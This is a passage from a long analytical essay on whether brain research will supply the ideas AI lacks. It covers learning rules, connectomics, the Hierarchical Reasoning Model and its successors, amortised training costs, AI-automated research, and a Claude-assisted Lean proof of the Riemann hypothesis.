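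*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026) gives good evidence that brains reuse parts. As monkeys switched between tasks, their brains combined the same patterns of sensory and motor activity in different ways. Newer results have weakened the evidence that AI can't do this. Rao and colleagues cite failures on the Tower of Hanoi and on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, but GPT-6 Astra has since mastered unfamiliar games that require planning. They also mention research in which the internal structure of transformers became increasingly tree-like during training, so a system may be able to learn to work with parts even if its designers don't build in a hierarchy.

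Episodic memory is memory of particular events. Rao and colleagues want a model to select which experiences to store, perhaps by keeping the ones it predicted badly, and to recall them after they have left its context window. During an offline "sleep" phase, the model would train on new combinations of these memories. The hippocampus seems to do something similar. Software that saves and condenses a model's record already provides part of the benefit, which is good evidence that machines need such a memory. Training on the stored episodes is harder because it brings back the problem of forgetting.

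Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and learn, could help determine what to store. Doug Burger, who hosted the discussion between Ahmad and Fusi, recalls Hawkins's example of a basement step that has always been a few inches off. After fixing it, you forget and nearly fall the next time you go down, but by the third or fourth time the new step feels normal. Ahmad says a flood of these chemicals can make learning very fast in such a moment, as when someone touches a hot stove, without disturbing everything else the person knows.

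The equivalent in an artificial network would be raising the learning rate for one important event. Programmers can do this with one line of code, and some experimental models already adjust their memories more after a surprise. But a large change to a network's weights can damage other knowledge. It would probably be more useful to know how the brain limits the change to the right connections, which Ahmad's example doesn't explain.

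### Which ingredient matters?

The theorists disagree about what AI lacks, and also about which parts of today's AI are worth keeping.

| | What AI mainly lacks | View of current methods |
|---|---|---|
| Marblestone | Rich innate training signals | Architectures and learning rules are largely solved |
| Byrnes | The cortex's learning algorithm | LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm |
| Leadholm and colleagues | Reference frames and learning through movement | Replace deep learning with copies of a column |
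| Rao and colleagues | Actions, reusable parts and episodic memory | Use transformers as components |

Marblestone and Byrnes share a theory of the brain but draw nearly opposite lessons from it. In Marblestone's view, AI researchers should study the part of the brain that steers, which is less than 10% of the whole. Byrnes thinks that part may be easy to replace and that the difficulty lies in the rest. Marblestone holds his view loosely and says he doesn't strongly claim that LLMs can't get there. He wants much better tools and a map of the brain so that neuroscientists can answer such questions.

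There may also be no single missing ingredient. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which Byrnes disputes, attributes most of the human advantage to head starts, network size and practice in a world model. It gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person, given about two years of varied driving and some familiar training techniques. Two years is still far more driving than a teenager needs, but this approach would require no discovery about the brain.

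This disagreement is a serious problem for premise 4. Neuroscientists can currently give engineers a list of possibilities but no reliable way to choose between them. Machine-learning researchers already have some version of nearly everything on the list, and they can build and test the candidates without waiting for neuroscientists to find out which the brain uses.

Even Byrnes's theory doesn't require AI research to follow neuroscience. He expects AI researchers to arrive at a brain-like design eventually, and thinks progress depends mainly on people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. Someone could find the algorithm that way and learn only later that the cortex uses it too. His argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect advanced AI to resemble the brain than to expect it to be derived from the brain.

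## Would the missing ideas come from neuroscience?

Premise 4 is that studying the brain will supply the missing ideas sooner than other approaches will. Children learn to talk from a few tens of millions of words, so a physical system can do this, but finding out how children do it may or may not be the quickest way to build one.

The missing ideas could come about in four ways. Neuroscientists could discover how the brain learns, and engineers could copy it. Machine-learning researchers could find a method of their own through mathematics and trial and error, as they did with ensembles. They could also find the brain's method by chance, and neuroscientists could notice the match afterwards. Or AI systems that do research could find the answer. Premise 4 is true only if neuroscientists find the missing ideas first.

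### What AI has borrowed so far

The artificial neuron is the clearest example of an idea AI took from neuroscience. McCulloch and Pitts reduced a nerve cell to a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, a conversation with Paul Middlebrooks (2024), Zador, a leading advocate of NeuroAI, doubts that anyone would have thought of computing with many simple elements and adjustable connections without a rough model of the brain. That seems plausible, since nothing in the engineering of the 1940s suggested this approach.

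Convolutional networks, the kind behind AlexNet, are based on a more specific finding about the brain. Around 1960 Hubel and Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and complex cells responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. They trained it with backpropagation, which did not come from the cortex. The design did not transform the field until 2012, half a century after the discovery in cats. By 2020 researchers at Google had shown that a transformer could replace this design and match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough images.

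In most of the other well-known cases, the algorithm came first.

| Idea | In AI | In the brain | What engineers took from the brain finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943 | Known earlier | The basic design |
| Convolutional network | 1980 | Around 1960 | Layers of local detectors |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1980s | 1990s | Nothing |
| Experience replay | 1992 | 1994 | A later justification |
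| Successor representation | 1993 | 2017 | Nothing |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | 2017 | 2020 | Nothing |
| Transformer | 2017 | No close match | Little or nothing |

Replay shows how credit for an idea can shift toward neuroscience. In its 2015 *Nature* paper on its Atari program, DeepMind called replay a "biologically inspired" mechanism. The references for that phrase include work on memory in the brain, but also Long-Ji Lin's 1993 thesis on reinforcement learning for robots.

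For the two less familiar entries, too, the algorithm came before the evidence from the brain. Ordinary temporal-difference learning keeps a single estimate of the reward to expect. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind had a program learn the whole range of possible rewards instead, which it can do by keeping many estimates, some more sensitive to good surprises and others to bad ones. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in much the same way. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, describes each situation by the situations likely to follow it. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues showed that it fits the activity of cells in the hippocampus. Zador and colleagues reverse this order when they present both as neuroscience-inspired ideas that reinforcement learning has made concrete.

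Zador told Middlebrooks that the transformer is "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI, because it looks very little like anything he expects to find in a brain. He put its success down to how well it suits today's graphics chips. Two years later, the workshop paper on which he is first author counted the transformer's attention among neuroscience's contributions, citing a 1985 study in which neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded less to stimuli the animals were ignoring. Zador's earlier remark is more convincing, because the transformer's attention is a formula for weighing up words and shares only a name and a very general principle with what those neurons do.

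### The missing failures

Even an accurate list of successes is weak evidence of how productive neuroscience is as a source of ideas. Suppose researchers try 200 ideas from the brain, of which 4 work, and 2,000 from elsewhere, of which 20 work. Ideas from the brain then have the higher success rate, 2% against 1%. If researchers had tried 1,000 ideas from the brain and only the same 4 had worked, the rate would be 0.4%, but the list of successes would be identical.

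Etter mentions a long history of unsuccessful attempts to use ideas from neuroscience in artificial networks, and suggests that these failures often reflect how little we understand about biological computation. That may be so, but if we explain every failure this way, no result could count against borrowing from the brain.

His survey includes some attempts that worked without giving engineers a reason to switch. In feedback alignment, a network sends its errors back through fixed random connections, which avoids the implausible requirement that they match the forward ones. In the two-layer network from the discussion of learning rules, the change to the first layer becomes

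Δ*W*₁ = η(*Be*)*x*ᵀ,

where the random matrix *B* replaces *W*₂ᵀ. Surprisingly, the network still learns, because its forward weights adjust until the random feedback points in a useful direction. A related method, which copies only the signs of the forward weights, comes close to backpropagation on a large image-recognition test. Like predictive coding, these methods make it easier to believe that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but they give engineers nothing better.

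The record is also biased against neuroscience in some ways. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, nearly all of it on transformers, so engineers have had far more attempts than the few people who try to turn brain research into algorithms. Neuroscience may therefore be more productive per attempt than the record suggests, although making more attempts still gives engineers an advantage in finding the missing ideas first. Comparing dates also misses the ideas that researchers carry between the fields. Dayan and Hassabis, for example, both worked on brains and algorithms.

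In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone described the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's view that researchers mostly find AI's concepts in the brain because those are the concepts they look for. Buzsáki wants neuroscientists to start from the brain's own activity and invent new vocabulary for it. If he is right, the brain could contain useful ideas that nobody in AI has a name for. Marblestone thinks some researchers should work this way, but he expects concepts from AI to be a fairly good guide. For example, convolutional networks predict activity in the visual system better than the models neuroscientists had built.

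### The case for expecting more from the brain

NeuroAI researchers also point to neuroscience's new instruments, which is a better argument than the historical one. Neuroscientists can now record from thousands of neurons at once, switch chosen types of cell on and off with light, and map complete circuits. Ideas borrowed from the brain could therefore be much more exact than past ones, which relied on a few recordings and a lot of speculation.

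In August 2025, about seventy researchers and programme managers met at a US National Science Foundation workshop to work out what AI should borrow next. Zador and colleagues organise the results around three gaps that they don't expect scaling to close.

One weakness of current AI is in dealing with the physical world. AI can pass the bar exam, but no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Animals' bodies and brains evolved together, so the body does some of what the nervous system would otherwise have to do. For example, tendons store and release energy as an animal runs. A human fingertip also has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre. The researchers propose designing a robot's body and controller together too, and having the robot learn by predicting the results of its own actions.

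Another gap is in learning after training ends. The proposed remedies are memories that change at different speeds, chemical-like signals that control when and how much to learn, and layers of control in which fast reflexes keep the system safe while slower layers plan. The reflex that steadies your gaze when you turn your head shows how such layers can cooperate. It takes about ten milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. New glasses make the reflex slightly wrong, and the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days. The correction then moves to the brainstem, where it runs at full speed, freeing the cerebellum for other work.

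The remaining gap is in energy efficiency. Zador and colleagues put the electricity needed to train a frontier model at around 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, roughly 16,000 times less. They want chips that copy the brain's ways of saving energy, such as keeping most neurons silent at any moment. Such chips would make AI cheaper to run, but they wouldn't by themselves reduce the amount of data it needs.

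For data, they suggest starting from something better than random weights. The genome cannot list every connection in the brain, so it must contain compact rules for growing them. Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov have tested a simple version of this idea. They used a small network *g* to generate the weights of a large one:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *g*(*i*, *j*).

The small network takes in the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Zador says that it could be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the weights it generated, and that the large network, without any further learning, did almost as well as a trained one. The compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks, perhaps because compression discards accidental detail. In this case, a biological fact did lead to an experiment in AI. But ordinary training has to take the place of evolution, and that training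 still requires plenty of data.

Several of the workshop's proposals also have roots in engineering. Zador and colleagues trace layered control in robots to a 1986 design by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who later called modelling brains and computers on each other a cul-de-sac. They also acknowledge that few neuroscientists can express their findings in a form engineers can use, and few AI researchers know enough neuroscience to help, so insights can go unused for years. They propose training people in both fields, which is sensible but slow.

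### Birds, planes and spaghetti

Zador rejects the common objection that AI doesn't need neuroscience because nobody designs an airliner by studying birds. He says the comparison gets the goal wrong. A 747 can carry tons of cargo across an ocean, and computers can multiply enormous numbers, but AI researchers want a machine that can do whatever a person can. In his analogy, this is like trying to build something as birdlike as possible, able to swoop through a forest and take a fish from the water. He says anyone building that would do well to look closely at how birds do it.

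This is a good reason to study animals if you want a robot that behaves like one. It is a weaker argument in general, because a machine can match what people do without doing it the same way, as Zador himself learned. Until the week he first used ChatGPT, he was sure that no language model would be any good without grounding, meaning experience that connects words to the physical world. He had argued this with people at DeepMind and Google who already had such models. Afterwards, he took some comfort when an early version of ChatGPT gave a wrong answer about the problem with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 answered the question at length. Zador readily admits he was wrong, and now says language is more self-contained than he had realised, but only a tiny part of what people do.

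A longer report from the workshop, to which Zador and colleagues contributed statements, nevertheless proposes that general intelligence requires a body. It accepts that LLMs may already show "simulated" rather than actual general intelligence. The hypothesis is difficult to test unless someone specifies a task that only actual general intelligence can do.

### Mapping the wiring

Marblestone's main hope is connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons. In the standard method, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. The resulting map is called a connectome.

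In 2024 researchers published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells, four kilometres of nerve fibre and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what the cells did with how they were connected. It is the most detailed combined record of neural activity and wiring so far, but it covers about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain.

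Mapping a whole mammal brain is still expensive. Marblestone cites a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that the first complete mouse connectome would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, which his organisation supports, is trying to bring that down to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times bigger, so if mapping a mouse brain cost $10 million to $30 million, simple scaling gives $10 billion to $30 billion for a human one. Marblestone doubts that we need to map every human neuron, and would rather map a whole mouse brain, the steering regions of a human brain, and the brains of several other mammals with different social instincts. He thinks that hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars would pay for real progress on this, which is not much money by the AI industry's standards.

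### Why a wiring map may not reveal a learning rule

A connectome records the result of learning, and different learning rules can produce the same result. Suppose the network with two inputs and two weights from the discussion of forgetting has to learn that the input (1, 1) should give 2. If it learns by reducing its error, both weights rise from 0 to 1 and stop. A Hebbian rule instead strengthens a connection whenever its input and the correct output are active together, up to a maximum of 1. Under that rule both weights also rise to 1 and stop, so we can't tell from a map of the finished network which rule it used.

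A second lesson could distinguish the two learning rules. If the same input should now give 1, the error-reducing network lowers both weights to 0.5, while the Hebbian network leaves them unchanged. To find out how a network learns, we need to see it change, which we can't do with a brain that has been sliced.

In 2025, for example, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported that neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex were more likely to connect to each other if they had similar responses, as we would expect from a Hebbian rule. But when they trained an artificial recurrent network on a simple task with ordinary machine-learning methods, it developed a similar pattern.

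A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines a circuit's behaviour, such as how quickly each cell responds and which chemicals are changing its activity. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from it.

A map can be very useful when combined with other information. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fly's visual system using its known wiring. They didn't know the strengths of the connections or the properties of the cells, so they set these by training the model with backpropagation until it could detect motion. The model then predicted the responses of many individual cell types, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. This was an impressive result for neuroscience, but the learning rule came from deep learning, and the researchers were not trying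 to find out how a fly's brain learns.

Dwarkesh put a similar objection to Marblestone. Researchers can read every weight in an LLM and still can't say why it is intelligent. Their knowledge of how it learns comes from having built it. Marblestone replied that he wants to describe the brain as engineers describe an LLM, by its architecture, learning rule, starting state and training signals, rather than trace how it represents a particular concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A connectome would supply an enormous number of constraints on that description at once. It could show, for instance, how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual ones. Neuroscientists don't know even these basic things, and finding them out one experiment at a time is very slow.

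This is a reasonable answer, and it fits Marblestone's own theory best. If AI mainly lacks a rich set of innate training signals, a map of where those signals come from and where they go would be close to what engineers need. If it lacks the cortex's learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, a map would narrow the options but probably wouldn't identify the algorithm.

### A test case: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

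The most widely discussed brain-inspired system of 2025 came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took three principles from neuroscience: the brain works in a hierarchy, its higher levels change more slowly than its lower ones, and it has many feedback loops. Their model, HRM, has two modules that pass information back and forth. At every step, the fast module updates its state,

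*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*),

where *x* is the puzzle. After every *T* steps, the slow module takes in the result,

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L),

and the fast module starts again from this new context. The model reads its answer from the slow state. It then repeats the whole process several times in an outer loop, each time trying to improve on its last answer.

HRM has only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples with no pretraining. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM's brain-inspired design seemed to have achieved human-like sample efficiency.

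ARC Prize's independent analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, then reported a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still remarkable for such a small model. But when the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without any tuning, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's. The outer loop, which lets the model revise its answer, mattered far more. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

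HRM was also less sample-efficient than it seemed. Its training set included the worked examples from the test puzzles, each in up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions. HRM identified each puzzle by a label it had learned in training, so it couldn't attempt a new puzzle without training again.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and made the fast one twice as deep. The simplified model matched or slightly outperformed the original on difficult Sudoku puzzles, and it trained in under half the time. All three researchers belong to MIT's Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, so this result did not come from people hostile to neuroscience.

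Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the biological argument in *Less is More*. She interprets the slow state as the model's current answer and the fast state as its rough working, so one small network can update both. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has at most 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues had avoided sending errors back through all the steps of the loop during training, partly because a brain couldn't plausibly do it. TRM sends them back through a full cycle, which greatly improved its results.

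Brain-inspired timing did turn out to matter, though. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged TRM's two states into one, its accuracy fell. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to use a single state without that loss. In their model, STRM, each number *s* in the state moves towards the network's latest output *o* at its own speed *a*:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *ao*.

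The fastest numbers hold only the latest output, while the slowest average over dozens of steps. The model reads its answer from the slower half.

The table gives accuracy on the same set of hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing.

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for sending back errors | 56.5% |
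| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with a single state | 71.9% |
| STRM | 91.2% |
| STRM with every number at the same moderate speed | 81.9% |
| STRM with no averaging | 55.0% |

So the two-module hierarchy was unnecessary, and the biologically plausible training shortcut hurt performance a lot. But mixing fast and slow timescales added about nine points. Glass and colleagues trace this idea to machine-learning papers from 2007 and 2014, although the averaging formula is also close to a standard simple model of how a neuron's voltage rises and decays. The benefits may also vary with the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared such models under common conditions in six domains and found that an explicit hierarchy helped in only some of them.

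In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a language model with one billion weights that uses the same design, and said that it needed up to 1,000 times fewer training tokens than leading models. A thousandth of 20 trillion tokens is 20 billion, which would be a huge saving but is still about 100 times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. According to Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the model trained on structured public datasets, and better data can also greatly reduce the amount of training needed. To show that the saving comes from the brain-inspired design, someone would have to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same datasets and compare the two.

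Tests like this are quick. HRM appeared in June 2025, and by October researchers had identified which parts mattered and built a smaller, better model. Brain research is much slower. Zador and colleagues hope for a rough working model of a mouse brain within five years and one based on a primate connectome within ten. Marblestone says connectomics won't matter much if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, but he guesses it is closer to ten years away. Brain research could produce a useful hint at any time, but for it to lead, machine-learning researchers would have to go most of that decade without finding the missing ideas themselves, despite testing new designs every few months.

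## Can AI be transformative without closing the gaps?

Even if nobody finds the missing ideas in the next decade, AI companies will keep selling models that need enormous amounts of data and stop learning once released. Premise 3, that advanced AI requires closing the learning gaps, is true almost by definition for human-level AI, but not for transformative AI. The machines of the industrial revolution changed the world even though each could do only one or two things.

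### Spreading the cost of learning

Dwarkesh compares an LLM to a person with a strange learning disability who has to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be old by the end of the training and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading in one training run, and the company can then run as many copies as it has chips for.

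Suppose a person can learn to check expense claims from 100 worked examples, while a model needs 100 million, a million times as many. At $10 an example, it costs $1,000 to train the person and $1 billion to train the model. If *F* is the cost of training, *N* is the number of claims the learner goes on to check, and *c* is the cost of checking each one, the average cost per claim is

*F*/*N* + *c*.

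A person who needs $1,000 of training and checks 10,000 claims, at $20 of paid time each, costs $20.10 per claim. A model that needs $1 billion of training and checks two billion claims, at $1 of computing each, costs $1.50 per claim. Training the model costs a million times more but adds only 50 cents to the cost of each claim. The model becomes cheaper after about 52 million claims.

This is the amortisation argument, and it works well for common tasks. Dwarkesh takes the AI companies' rapidly growing revenue as a sign that a lot of office work is common enough for the argument to apply.

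Spreading the cost of training over many uses works badly for rare tasks. If only 10,000 claims of this kind ever needed checking, the billion-dollar training run would add $100,000 to the cost of each. Even a model that needed only a thousand times as many examples as a person would cost about $101 per claim, five times what the person costs.

### Skills that only one workplace needs

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Dwarkesh thinks this misses the point. The researcher could train the model, but it would learn how macrophages look on slides prepared in that laboratory,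 and the biologist has dozens of other small tasks that are just as specific to the lab. A human assistant learns each of them from a few words of correction.

Some knowledge doesn't exist when a model is trained. The first engineers to investigate an unexpected crack in a new type of turbine have no earlier cases to study, and what they learn in the first week determines what they try in the second. Dwarkesh says that the amount of work like this depends more on the nature of jobs than on AI. He counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than today.

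In-context learning covers part of this. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game can probably learn to recognise one laboratory's macrophages from a few labelled slides in its input. Skills that take a person months to learn are harder to pick up this way.

A reader of Dwarkesh's essay proposed another solution, which is to treat all the copies of a model as one learner. If the model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but 10,000 copies gather it at once, the group learns ten times as fast as the person. This could work for tax advice or customer service, where the copies meet similar problems and can pool what they learn. It doesn't help when experience is scarce. The reader admits, for example, that nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

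### Letting AI find the missing idea

The AI companies' more ambitious plan is to automate AI research before closing the gaps, then have the automated researchers work out how to make AI learn efficiently.

Dwarkesh found this very implausible in December 2025. People have been looking for such an algorithm for most of a century, and he didn't see how a machine without a child's ability to learn would find it. He compared the plan to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but expects to make it up in volume. He also thought the companies' behaviour counted against it, because a company about to automate its best researchers wouldn't need to pay consultants to teach its models PowerPoint. But this is weak evidence, since companies also need revenue while they wait.

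The same reader answered that the automated researchers don't have to be geniuses, as long as they speed up the research that people already do. If continual learning is 15 years away at today's pace, and AI makes research five times faster, it would be three years away. By this argument, an inefficient learner that is very good at writing code and analysing experiments could be enough.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to show how far this has gone. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and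 a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI leads, meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. Claude models did the rating, so they may have overrated or underrated their own contribution. More importantly, the index measures who does the work and how closely people supervise it, not the quality of the ideas. A company could score very high with models that competently carried out other people's ideas.

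It doesn't measure speed either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed that separately, and according to AP's (2026) summary, it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the doubling is real and lasts, 15 years of research would take seven and a half, which is a large reduction but still much longer than the reader's three years.

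Some evidence about AI's research judgement comes from a test reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic used difficult moments from real research sessions to test whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This skill is useful, but designing a project is harder than choosing the next step in one that someone else designed.

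*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a test of the harder skill, in which frontier AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote it up. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The paper describes a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results can be definitively checked, where AI has improved very quickly. Findings like these go out of date fast, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

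### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some critics think the plan must fail because a language model can't come up with anything fundamentally new. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to co-found Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net. More data and weights make the mesh finer, he said, but always leave holes. He thinks a model with a fixed design and fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but can't, by itself, generate truly new ideas. Byrnes's argument that a model with fixed weights can't imitate a long process of learning supports a similar conclusion.

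Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because a proof is either right or wrong and nobody can look up the answer to an open problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than √*x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

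In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and failed, but it improved a related result about primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct. The maintainers had confirmed that the code stated the right theorem and had run several independently written checkers on it.

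Alpöge's account of the discovery, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, helps show what was new. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has *m* zeros at each of *n* solutions, then

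*n* × *m* ≤ *d*, so *n* ≤ *d*/*m*.

The limit gets tighter as the number of repeats increases. But repeated zeros can be detected by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers, so mathematicians had lacked a good equivalent for the ordinary primes.

Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas, one of them recent and surprising, in a simplified version of the problem. He steered the work towards a similar situation in the actual problem, where a chain of "theta lifts" (operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another) could replace the repeats. Claude proposed that for primes up to *X* the chain should have √*X* links. Alpöge describes this as one of dozens of such moments, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

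Claude therefore contributed ideas as well as labour, but it is less clear whether any of them was a new concept. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terry Tao noticed large parts of two major modern research programmes in it. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed long before Claude. On this evidence, the proof looks like an extraordinary combination of known concepts, although mathematicians have barely begun to work out what it contains.

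That refutes the simple version of the claim, that LLMs fail whenever a problem has no close match in their training data. It doesn't refute the version about concepts, but a better learning algorithm might also be a new combination of old ideas, as the transformer largely was.

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a simple idea can elude people who invest heavily in looking for it, as he thinks the brain's learning algorithm has. The comparison is still a reply to the objection that a simple algorithm would have been found by now. But a language model has since helped to prove the hypothesis, so the comparison now also suggests that LLMs might find the algorithm.

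### What the human and the checker contributed

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, calls the result amazing but doesn't think it shows much about AI in general. He argues that AI couldn't have produced the proof without Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who guided the process for months. He adds that the proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing, and that medicine and business have nothing like this. He compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a spectacular success that led to little outside chess.

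Torres is clearly right about Alpöge's role. It is less clear that AI always needs such a guide, because he also cites Quanta's comparison with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers tax questions.

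Marcus's point about checking is the most important one. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give a better than 99% chance of finding a correct solution. Now suppose the only check is a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. Out of every thousand attempts, the reviewer will accept about ten bad answers and at most about one good one, with no way to tell them apart. The same model is extremely useful with the perfect checker but nearly useless with this reviewer.

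A checker also reduces the need for human data, because reinforcement learning, as Dwarkesh describes it, turns computing power into training data. Where a reliable check exists, a company can therefore train a skill by using more computation. The model is no more sample-efficient, but its inefficiency matters much less.

A good deal of AI research is checkable. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Sample efficiency is an unusually good target for automated research because an AI researcher can train each new design on the same 100 million tokens and measure how well it predicts unseen text. Researchers quickly took apart the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which shows how productive this kind of search can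 be.

Continual learning is harder to check, because the test is whether a system is still improving after a year in a job. A shorter test might reward designs that fail later, but each long test delays the next attempt. A method that works in a small model might also fail in a large one. So automated research may find a way to learn from less data long before it finds a way to learn continually. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, considers the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how automated research will develop, and that still seems right.

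### Brilliant and unreliable

Four days after the proof appeared, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeated attempt.

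If we read the stricter standard as four attempts at each of four variants, a model has to give 16 correct answers in a row to pass a group. A model that was right 97% of the time, with randomly spread errors, would pass only about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular groups, which means the models have specific weaknesses as well as occasional lapses. Most of these weaknesses are visual, since 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about perception, and more time to reason helped far less on those questions than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

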